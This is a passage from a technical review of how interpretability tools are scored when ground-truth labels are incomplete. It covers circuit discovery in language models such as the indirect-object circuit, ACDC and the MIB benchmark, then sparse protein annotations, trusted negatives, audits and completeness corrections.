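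The tests would also need a positive control, a set of well-established links that any adequate method should find. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the attention study has no decisive one, so its negative results could partly reflect an insensitive test. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) included such controls when they tested whether five interpretability methods could locate the DNA sites where transcription factors bind. All five methods had a median overlap above 0.5 with the known sites for CTCF, which has a long and distinctive binding site, but most scores for SP1 and TBP were close to zero. The CTCF result shows that the scoring procedure could detect a correct explanation, so the failures on SP1 and TBP are more informative.

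## Circuit discovery in language models, scored against circuits found by hand

For language models, the reference is often another team's explanation of how the model does a task. Like a database, this explanation can have gaps. It can also include parts that don't belong, which can make measured precision too high.

The explanation is usually a circuit, which consists of the components of a network, and the connections (edges) between them, that carry out one behaviour. In a transformer, the components are mostly attention heads and feed-forward blocks (MLPs). Each component's output can reach every later component, so edges far outnumber components. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 144 attention heads but more than 32,000 edges.

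### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit GPT-2 small uses to finish a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is Mary, the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of their sentences. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. The average difference was 3.56.

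The team worked backwards from the output, replacing one head's signal along a chosen path with its signal from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, that path mattered. They found 26 heads in seven classes. The three main classes are duplicate-token heads, which detect that John occurs twice; S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from John; and name-mover heads, which copy the remaining name to the output.

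To test this account, the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average over the three-name sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, which they used to measure its faithfulness.

A faithful circuit can still be missing components. When the team knocked out the name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads and then tested for further omissions. Their completeness test removes the same set of heads *K* from the circuit *C* and from the whole model *M*, and compares the average logit difference *F* that remains:

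$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, this gap should be small for every *K*. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the team chose heads one by one to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was incomplete. The team also left all the MLPs in place without studying them, although the model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

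Wang and colleagues found that the four S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) later found that the best way to divide these signals between whole heads was to assign position to heads 7.3 (layer 7, head 3), 7.9 and 8.6, and the name to head 8.10.

### How ACDC turned circuits into labels

Finding a circuit by hand takes a long time, so Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for its edges in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and moves towards the input. At each component, it tests the incoming edges one at a time by replacing the edge's signal with the signal from an altered prompt. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge.

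The researchers scored ACDC against circuits from earlier studies. They counted every edge in the hand-found circuit as a positive and every other edge as a negative, which is closed-world scoring again. They varied the threshold and calculated the area under the ROC curve. For comparison, they adapted two older pruning methods: subnetwork probing, which learns which components to switch off, and HISP, which ranks components by gradients. The "Greater-Than" task involves completing year ranges, and "Docstring" involves naming variables in Python documentation.

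| Reference circuit | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Indirect object, optimising the logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |

The methods in the first three rows try to preserve the model's whole output distribution. The last row uses the logit difference instead, and the ranking reverses. One reason is that the hand-found circuit includes "negative" heads that lower the score of the right name, and keeping them doesn't help a search for a high logit difference.

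These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) soon reported a higher average area for a much faster method, which estimates the effect of replacing each edge using two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

### Gaps and wrong entries in the reference

Conmy and colleagues wrote that the reference circuits they used as labels were "likely to have included extraneous edges and miss more important edges".

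Conmy and colleagues built the indirect-object reference from Wang and colleagues' description of connections between classes of heads. They connected every head in one class to every head in the next, and added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs. This produced 1,041 edges, some of which are probably extraneous. For Greater-Than, they knowingly left edges out, because including every early connection that the original study allowed would have more than doubled the size of the circuit.

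The docstring circuit found by hand had both kinds of error. It included heads 0.2 and 0.4, which turned out to be irrelevant to the task, and Conmy and colleagues dropped them from the reference. The original eight-head version also lacked head 1.0, which ACDC found and the original researchers later added.

Other discrepancies remain unresolved. With a low threshold on the indirect-object task, ACDC kept 443 edges, including some through heads 9.2 and 11.11, which Wang and colleagues had not reported. Conmy and colleagues describe many of the additional heads as extraneous, but we cannot verify this against Wang and colleagues' circuit because that circuit may be incomplete.

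A small example shows what each kind of error does. Suppose the true circuit has ten edges and a tool returns exactly those ten.

| Edges in the reference | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 genuine (3 missing) | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| 10 genuine, 3 wrong | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 7 genuine, 3 wrong (3 missing) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the hand-found circuit includes a wrong edge, a tool that correctly leaves it out is charged with a false negative. Wrong edges and missing edges both lower a perfect tool's score, so the score can seem like a lower bound.

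But a second tool could return the ten edges in the last row's reference, including the three wrong ones. Its measured precision, recall and F1 would all be 1.0, although their true values are 0.70. Wrong entries in the reference therefore remove the guarantee that measured precision is never too high.

Wrong edges in the reference can also lower the area under the ROC curve more than missing ones, because circuit edges are rare. Suppose 1% of the edges outside the indirect-object reference, about 320, belong to the circuit. If they are a random sample of the circuit's edges, their omission would lower a true area of 0.95 only to 0.945. If a fifth of the reference edges were also wrong, the earlier formula for false labels gives an area of 0.86, close to ACDC's 0.869. The formula assumes that the wrong edges are random, but here they would mostly involve heads that do belong to the circuit,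 so the real effect is probably smaller.

### Tools that already know the answer

A tool is most likely to repeat a reference's mistakes if it has seen the reference. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent, based on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, that runs experiments on the components of a known circuit and describes what each one does. The agent appeared competitive when they scored its descriptions against human explanations for six circuits. They then asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it experimental results, and it listed specific heads and their roles from memory.

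The agent's accuracy fell substantially when the team mixed enough shuffled data into its experimental results, so it was not relying on memory alone. But agreement with a famous circuit is weak evidence that a tool based on a language model can analyse a new circuit.

The human explanations were sometimes doubtful too. An earlier study had called head 2.6 in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support that. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Scoring the agent's disagreement as an error would penalise it for finding a problem with the label.

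### Models with a circuit known by construction

One solution is to build a model around a chosen circuit. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which parts carry out each step.

Even then, the list of correct edges depends on how a researcher tests them. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr models, one of which reverses a list. On that model, ACDC's area under the ROC curve was 0.200, far below chance, when it replaced signals with those from altered inputs, and 1.000 when it replaced them with zeros.

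*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) traced the problem to the reference. In the other Tracr model, one listed edge carries only the positions of the items. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing that signal with one from another input changes nothing, while replacing it with zeros destroys it. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit only under the test that uses zeros. Once Miller and colleagues matched the reference to the test and made all three methods work on edges, all three recovered both circuits perfectly.

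Tracr models are also very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they never store several features in overlapping directions, as ordinary networks seem to do. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. Their training combines three requirements:

1. The model must give the correct output.
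2. If the researchers replace the activation of a circuit component with its value from another input, the output must change as the known circuit predicts.
3. If they do the same to a component outside the circuit, the output must not change.

They added the third requirement. Without it, components outside the intended circuit still influenced the output, so the supposed ground truth would also have been incomplete. The resulting weights resemble those of ordinarily trained models much more closely than Tracr's do.

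On 16 of these models, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004), and basic attribution patching did poorly. Syed and colleagues had found that attribution patching beat ACDC. Errors in the hand-found references could explain the reversal, but so could the artificial training. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were very small, which disadvantages gradient-based methods such as attribution patching. Integrated gradients, a variant that averages gradients over several steps between the altered and original inputs, did about as well as ACDC.

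InterpBench models have known circuits but are less realistic than language models. Each is tiny and performs one task, whereas a language model performs thousands with shared components. The ground truth is also slightly imperfect, because components outside the circuit affected the output when the researchers set them to zero. Gupta and colleagues suggest treating the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because a method that fails on these models is unlikely to succeed on large ones. This seems reasonable for failures that don't come from the unusual gradients.

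### Scoring a circuit by its effect on behaviour

The other solution does without a reference circuit. Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) asks how well the selected edges reproduce the model's behaviour when every other edge carries a signal from an altered prompt. With *m* as the logit difference, *N* as the full model and ∅ as the model with everything replaced, the faithfulness of a circuit *C* is

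$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. A method must supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The CPR score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and is higher for circuits that perform the task well. The CMD score is the area between that curve and 1, so it gets worse when a circuit outperforms the model as well as when it underperforms. The best possible CMD is 0.

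The benchmark covers four tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters, too large for anyone to have mapped their circuits by hand. It also includes one InterpBench-style model with a known indirect-object circuit, so the two approaches can be compared on the same task.

| Method | Area under the ROC curve, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
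|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Replacing each edge in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, average signals | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The two approaches rank the methods very differently. Replacing each edge in turn gives the best score on GPT-2 small but does worse than random edges on the known circuit. Information flow routes, which selects edges by the similarity of signals without any intervention, ties with integrated gradients on the known circuit but does far worse on behaviour. The first column comes from a single small model, and Mueller and colleagues ran the slow edge-by-edge method on fewer examples, so neither result is strong evidence about the methods in general. The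 behaviour scores also favour methods that use altered prompts, because the benchmark itself uses them.

Researchers have continued to use these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition run on the benchmark, found that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reported that its new method achieved CPR and CMD comparable to those of attribution patching, with no hand-found circuit as a reference.

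### Many circuits can pass the same test

A behavioural score can't identify one correct circuit. In 2022, Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for their 26-head circuit, so the simpler circuit scored better on faithfulness. Only the completeness tests with random sets and whole classes showed that it left out more of what the model uses.

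The score also depends on details of the test. Miller and colleagues re-examined the 87% faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit and found that other reasonable test choices gave values above 100% or below 0%. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, so a good average can hide many cases in which the circuit behaves unlike the model. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most studies keep all the outgoing connections of each selected component. This can inflate the score, because connections that the discovery method never selected then contribute to the circuit's output.

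In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found that circuits from attribution patching are not always faithful, even when they share many components with hand-found circuits. When they used the logit difference to rank edges for the indirect-object task, these circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits found by replacing each edge in turn quickly passed 0.8. A few missing edges can break a circuit, but overlap counts them the same as trivial ones, so Hanna and colleagues recommend measuring faithfulness separately. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports overlap, recovery of behaviour and usefulness in applications as separate results because they can disagree.

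## How to score a tool when only part of the truth is labelled

Researchers cannot build a protein whose functions are all known, the way they can build a small transformer around a known circuit. For most biological concepts, they have to use an incomplete reference. Six methods can help, and a study can combine several of them.

| Method | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score on dense labels | The dense labels describe the same concept | Low if an algorithm produces them |
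| Audit flagged and rejected items | The checkers can recognise the concept | Hours of expert time, or months in a laboratory |
| Use trusted negatives | The chosen negatives are real and as hard as ordinary ones | Low once a list exists |
| Correct for completeness | Labels are missing uniformly, and the estimate of *c* is good | Almost none |
| Thin dense labels | The deletions resemble the real gaps | Computing time |
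| Check disagreements between probe and labels | The probe and the database make different mistakes | Expert time |

### Dense labels, where they exist

The simplest remedy is to score the tool on a concept with dense labels, such as the helix and strand labels from DSSP. The researcher trains one probe on the dense labels, fixes its layer and threshold, and scores the same predictions against both the dense and the sparse labels. If the sparse labels contain few errors, the difference between the two scores shows how much the missing labels change the score for that probe and concept.

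The correction for one concept doesn't apply to others. It differs even between helix and strand, whose labels come from the same database and algorithm. For a strand probe with a measured precision of 0.21, the helix figure of 90% from the Boltz-1 audit would give a corrected precision of 0.92, whereas the strand figure of 61% gives 0.69.

Scaling F1 by a fixed factor is no safer. Switching from sparse to dense labels raised the helix F1 from 0.41 to 0.85, a factor of about 2.1. The same factor would raise the signal peptide F1 from 0.76 to 1.58, above the maximum of 1. It would raise the disulfide bond F1 from 0.43 to 0.89, which is possible but no better justified.

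### Auditing the apparent false positives

If no dense labels exist, experts can check a sample of the apparent false positives:

1. Fix the tool's threshold before drawing the sample.
2. Draw items at random from all the apparent false positives, not just the most confident ones.
3. Mix them with labelled items and with unlabelled items that the tool rejected, and hide which is which from the checkers.
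4. Ask the checkers whether each item fits the concept's definition.
5. Use the share they confirm to correct the precision, as in the Boltz-1 audit.

If the checkers confirm 90 of 100 items, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 83 to 94%, provided the items are independent. Halving its width takes about four times as many items.

Residues from the same protein are not independent, because a probe that misreads one stretch of the chain usually gets several neighbouring residues wrong. If each protein contributes *m* residues and the results within a protein have a correlation of ρ, then *n* residues carry about as much information as

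$$\frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten residues from each of ten proteins and a correlation of 0.3, the 100 residues are worth about 27. The interval widens to about 73 to 97%.

It is better to check one residue from each of 100 proteins. The average should then give more weight to a protein with 50 apparent false positives than to one with two, because an unweighted average would not represent the apparent false positives as a whole.

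If the sample contains several residues per protein, the confidence interval should come from resampling whole proteins. For their F1 scores, Jedryszek and colleagues drew proteins at random with replacement 2,000 times, recalculated the score each time at the same threshold, and took the middle 95% of the results. The same procedure works for an audit, but it becomes unreliable when there are few proteins.

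Their helix audit probably covered thousands of residues, but these came from only 99 proteins, so its interval of 82 to 95% is slightly wider than the interval for 100 independent items.

### Auditing the rejected items

Checking only flagged items can correct precision but not recall. If the tool misses many unlabelled instances, its measured recall is too high, and only checking unlabelled items it rejected can reveal this.

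Suppose a data set has 10,000 items, 300 of them labelled. A tool flags 1,000 items, including 240 of the labelled ones, so its measured recall is 0.80. Checkers examine 100 of the 760 apparent false positives and find that 90 are real instances. They also examine 100 of the 8,940 unlabelled items that the tool rejected and find five real instances.

| | Measured | Corrected with both samples |
|---|---|---|
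| Precision | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| F1 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

The five instances imply that the tool missed about 447 unlabelled ones. That estimate is very uncertain, because finding five in 100 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.79. Checking 1,000 rejected items and finding 50 instances would narrow the range to between 0.59 and 0.70.

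The rejected sample therefore usually needs to be much larger than the flagged one, especially for rare concepts. Even if a sample of 100 rejected items contains no real instances, the true rate could be about 3%, which here would mean more than 250 missed instances. Checking more of the items just below the threshold is more efficient, as long as each item is weighted to reflect its chance of selection.

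Checkers' mistakes also matter more here. If they wrongly accept one negative in twenty, they will find about five "instances" in 100 rejected items even if there are none. Including known negatives in the sample would reveal this problem, as the randomly chosen genes did in the yeast experiment.

### Trusted negatives and the NoGO database

Another approach is to leave doubtful items out of the test and count an item as a negative only if there is evidence that it lacks the concept. The Gene Ontology rarely records such evidence for these trusted negatives. In *Negative Example Selection for Protein Function Prediction*, Youngs, Penfold-Brown and colleagues (2014) therefore used each protein's known functions to predict which other functions it lacks. They published the results as the NoGO database, which covers six organisms, including humans, mice and yeast.

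Their most accurate method, called SNOB, has three steps:

1. For every other function, calculate what share of the genes with that function also have the target function.
2. For each protein, average these shares over all its annotations.
3. Choose the proteins with the lowest averages as negatives.

Suppose the target is DNA repair. One protein has two annotations. Of the genes with one annotation, 30% also repair DNA, and of the genes with the other, 10% do, so the protein's average is 20%. A second protein also has two annotations, but its shares are 1% and 0%, so its average is 0.5%. SNOB would choose the second protein as a negative long before the first.

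NoGO also contains lists from two methods borrowed from text analysis, NETL and Rocchio. NETL treats a protein as a document and its annotations as words, then picks the proteins whose topics are least like those of the known positives. Rocchio is an older algorithm for classifying documents.

Youngs and his co-authors tested the methods on human annotations from October 2010, counting an error whenever a chosen negative had gained the function by October 2012. SNOB made the fewest errors, or tied for the fewest, in all three parts of the ontology. For RNA binding, the team also added 381 proteins from a laboratory screen to the 157 new annotations. NETL and Rocchio could then choose the most negatives without an error, while SNOB did best on long lists.

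One common shortcut treats genes with a sibling function (another function under the same parent term) as negatives. But a gene can have both functions, and the shortcut did no better than choosing negatives at random.

For a third test, the team used a set of yeast genes for mitochondrial organisation that they describe as exhaustively verified, with 341 positives and 4,625 negatives. The number of positives matches the Princeton study's final total, so this is almost certainly the same set. Since the set was created, 59 of the negatives had gained the annotation. If those annotations are right, about 15% of the 400 known positives had been labelled negative. These misses are unsurprising because the Princeton laboratory had mostly tested highly ranked genes.

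The measured error rates of trusted negatives underestimate the true rates. In the plant *Arabidopsis*, SNOB chose 313,592 negatives across 101 processes, and two years of new data contradicted 1,241 of them (0.4%). An earlier algorithm had made 1,806 errors on the same number of negatives. But an error only shows up if somebody studies the protein, and Youngs and colleagues accept that such rates are lower bounds. SNOB also needs existing annotations, so it can't assess unstudied proteins, and it can be wrong about "moonlighting" proteins, which have unusual combinations of functions.

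### Easy negatives make a tool look better

A method that picks the proteins least like the positives as negatives will leave out the hardest negatives. This is useful in training if it removes wrong labels, and Youngs and his co-authors found that their negatives improved function prediction in humans, mice and yeast. But leaving the hardest negatives out of a test set inflates the score.

Neumann, Roy and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *On the choice of negative examples for prediction of host-pathogen protein interactions*. Some researchers exclude a human protein from the negatives if its sequence resembles that of a protein known to interact with the pathogen. The paper varied the permitted similarity from 10% to 100%. Under the strictest limits, every program had a nearly perfect area under the precision-recall curve, even a simple classifier that only counts short runs of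 amino acids. Without a limit, the simple classifier did little better than chance, while the most elaborate program remained reasonably accurate. The strict limits had made the negatives so easy to identify that they hid most of the difference between poor and good programs.

Leaving hard negatives out of the scoring inflates a tool's precision. Suppose a tool finds 80 of 100 positives and wrongly flags 2% of 800 easy negatives and 20% of 100 hard ones. Its precision is 80/116, or 0.69. Without the hard negatives it is 80/96, or 0.83. Excluding every unlabelled histidine and cysteine would inflate a zinc-binding probe's precision in the same way, because these residues are the most likely to bind zinc and also the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

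*Finding function*, a paper on evaluation methods for genomic data, warns against a similar shortcut for protein interactions, which is to use pairs of proteins from different parts of the cell as negatives. Such pairs rarely interact, but they are unusually easy to classify.

Evolutionary trees may offer better negatives. *Benchmarking gene ontology function predictions using negative annotations* (2020) takes its negatives from experts' annotations of protein families, which makes them much more specific on average. Some should also be close relatives of the positives, and so hard to distinguish from them. The benchmark contains equal numbers of positives and negatives, so its precision figures do not apply to a whole genome.

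### Correcting for an estimated completeness

If labels are missing uniformly, dividing the measured precision by the completeness *c* gives the true precision, and recall needs no correction. Since *c* is usually a guess, it is better to report a range than a single corrected score, which would hide the uncertainty.

Suppose a probe has a measured precision of 0.24, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.36.

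| Assumed completeness | Corrected precision | Corrected F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 (impossible) | none |

If *c* is between 0.3 and 0.5, the true F1 is between 0.57 and 0.75. The calculated precision reaches 1 when *c* is 0.24, so the calculation is not valid for lower values. If a researcher has good evidence that *c* is 0.2, the probe probably finds labelled instances more easily than unlabelled ones, rather than being perfect, and the correction does not apply. With few labels, the result could also be due to chance.

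Boltz-1 is a real example. Swiss-Prot labels about one helix residue in six, and the measured precision was at least 0.26, so the correction would give an impossible precision above 1.5. The audit gave a sensible answer.

You can estimate *c* from a second database. If it lists 200 instances and the first database contains 60 of them, the first is about 30% complete. But both databases probably cover well-studied proteins better, so they overlap more than they would by chance. The estimate of *c* is then too high and the correction too small.

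Algorithms can also estimate the missing quantities from the data. In the twelve data sets that Jain and colleagues used, correcting the area under the precision-recall curve with estimated values usually helped a great deal. The Bank data set was an exception. With no false labels, its uncorrected area was off by 0.158 on average. Correcting it with the true values reduced the error to 0.029, but correcting it with estimates raised the error to 0.382. The paper's conclusion that corrected scores were "uniformly more accurate" is therefore too strong, but its advice to report the uncorrected and corrected scores together is sound.

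These algorithms may also do worse in practice than in published tests. Wang and colleagues point out in their benchmark that many positive-unlabelled methods choose their settings using known negatives, which a researcher with only a sparse database does not have.

Claesen and colleagues calculate bounds on a tool's score instead of a single value. Suppose 60 of 100 known positives rank above the tool's threshold. If the known positives are a random sample, the share of hidden positives above the threshold is probably between 50 and 69%. If we assume there are 200 hidden positives, 100 to 138 of them are above it. If the tool flagged 200 items, its precision is then between 0.80 and 0.99. This range allows for sampling error, but the researcher still has to repeat the calculation for other plausible numbers of hidden positives.

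### Thinning a dense set of labels

A gap between sparse and dense scores can have causes other than missing labels. One way to check is to remove labels from the dense set on purpose and see whether the score falls by as much as the observed gap. None of the studies discussed here has fully carried out this proposed control. The closest is the missing labels test by Oikarinen and colleagues, which checks only whether the score falls.

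The control would work as follows:

1. Score a probe against dense labels.
2. Delete labels until the set is as incomplete as the sparse database.
3. Score the same predictions again.
4. Repeat with many different random deletions, and compare the results with the score against the real sparse labels.

For random deletion, the formula for measured F1 already predicts the result. If precision and recall are equal, deleting labels multiplies F1 by 2*c*/(1 + *c*). Applied to Boltz-1, this gives:

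| Concept | F1 on dense labels | Estimated completeness of Swiss-Prot | F1 expected after thinning | F1 observed on Swiss-Prot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Strand | 0.83 | 0.33–0.50 | 0.41–0.55 | 0.33 |

Missing labels could have lowered the helix score even more than it fell. The strand score is lower than thinning alone would make it, so something else must have contributed.

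The real experiment would be more informative than the formula because it can reproduce the pattern of missing labels. Only 23 of the 99 Swiss-Prot proteins have any helix labels, so a realistic version would delete all the labels from most proteins and none from the rest. Deleting labels from individual residues at random would give a similar average but make the result look far more certain than it is.

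The experiment could also separate the effect of missing labels on training from their effect on scoring. The team would train a second probe on the thinned labels and score both probes against the complete set. Any difference between their scores would come from training. The drop in the first probe's score when it is scored against the thinned labels instead would come from scoring alone.

Thinning requires dense labels, so it can't test the sparsely labelled concepts that most need it. It also can't identify the cause of a fall in score with certainty, because a weak probe and a biased database could together produce the same fall as random gaps in the labels.

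### Using disagreements to find label errors

A probe can also help improve the labels. The researcher lists the held-out items on which the probe disagrees most strongly with the database, and experts check them. This finds missing labels much faster than checking items at random, because most random items are ordinary negatives.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports errors found this way in CoLA, a standard collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One sparse autoencoder feature in the language model Gemma-2-9B seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. When the researchers read the sentences that made it fire but were labelled grammatical, they found that many were ungrammatical. They reached the same conclusion using an ordinary logistic probe.

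They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 random sentences. The majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels, whereas an earlier check by native speakers had found 13% disagreement. Some of the difference could come from the models' own mistakes, so 25% is an uncertain estimate of the error rate.

The original labels, the logistic probe, a probe on 128 SAE features and the single feature were about equally accurate when measured against the majority vote. On the disputed sentences, the single feature did best and the logistic probe worst. This is weaker evidence for SAEs than it seems, because the original labels are wrong on all the disputed sentences by definition, so even random guessing would beat them there. Since the single feature was no more accurate overall, it must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. The study's general conclusion, that simple probes are about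 as good as SAEs at revealing problems in a data set, still seems right.

A probe can also learn a data set's flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one of the best features for telling human texts from ChatGPT texts in one collection fired mainly on punctuation. Their logistic probe also responded most strongly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. A probe that relies on such a pattern will agree with the labels for the wrong reason, and its disagreements will not point to real errors.

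Labels found this way also favour the tool whose predictions were checked. Suppose tools A and B each flag 180 items, including 80 of the 100 labelled instances, so both have an F1 of 0.57. Each also flags 50 real instances that have no labels, 20 of which both tools flag. If experts check only A's list and add its 50 instances to the database, A's F1 rises to 0.79 and B's only to 0.61, although the tools are equally good. To compare tools fairly, experts should check where every tool, including the baseline, disagrees with the labels, along with a random sample of items that no tool flagged.

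### What a paper should report

A reader can judge a score against incomplete labels if the paper gives:

- the source and version of the labels, and how an item comes to have one
- the estimated completeness for each concept, as a range, with the evidence for it
- precision and recall separately, stating whether recall is per item or per domain
- the base rate of the concept among all items and, if known, among unlabelled ones
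- the score of a simple baseline on the same labels
- the audit result for flagged and rejected items, with the number of items and proteins checked and a confidence interval
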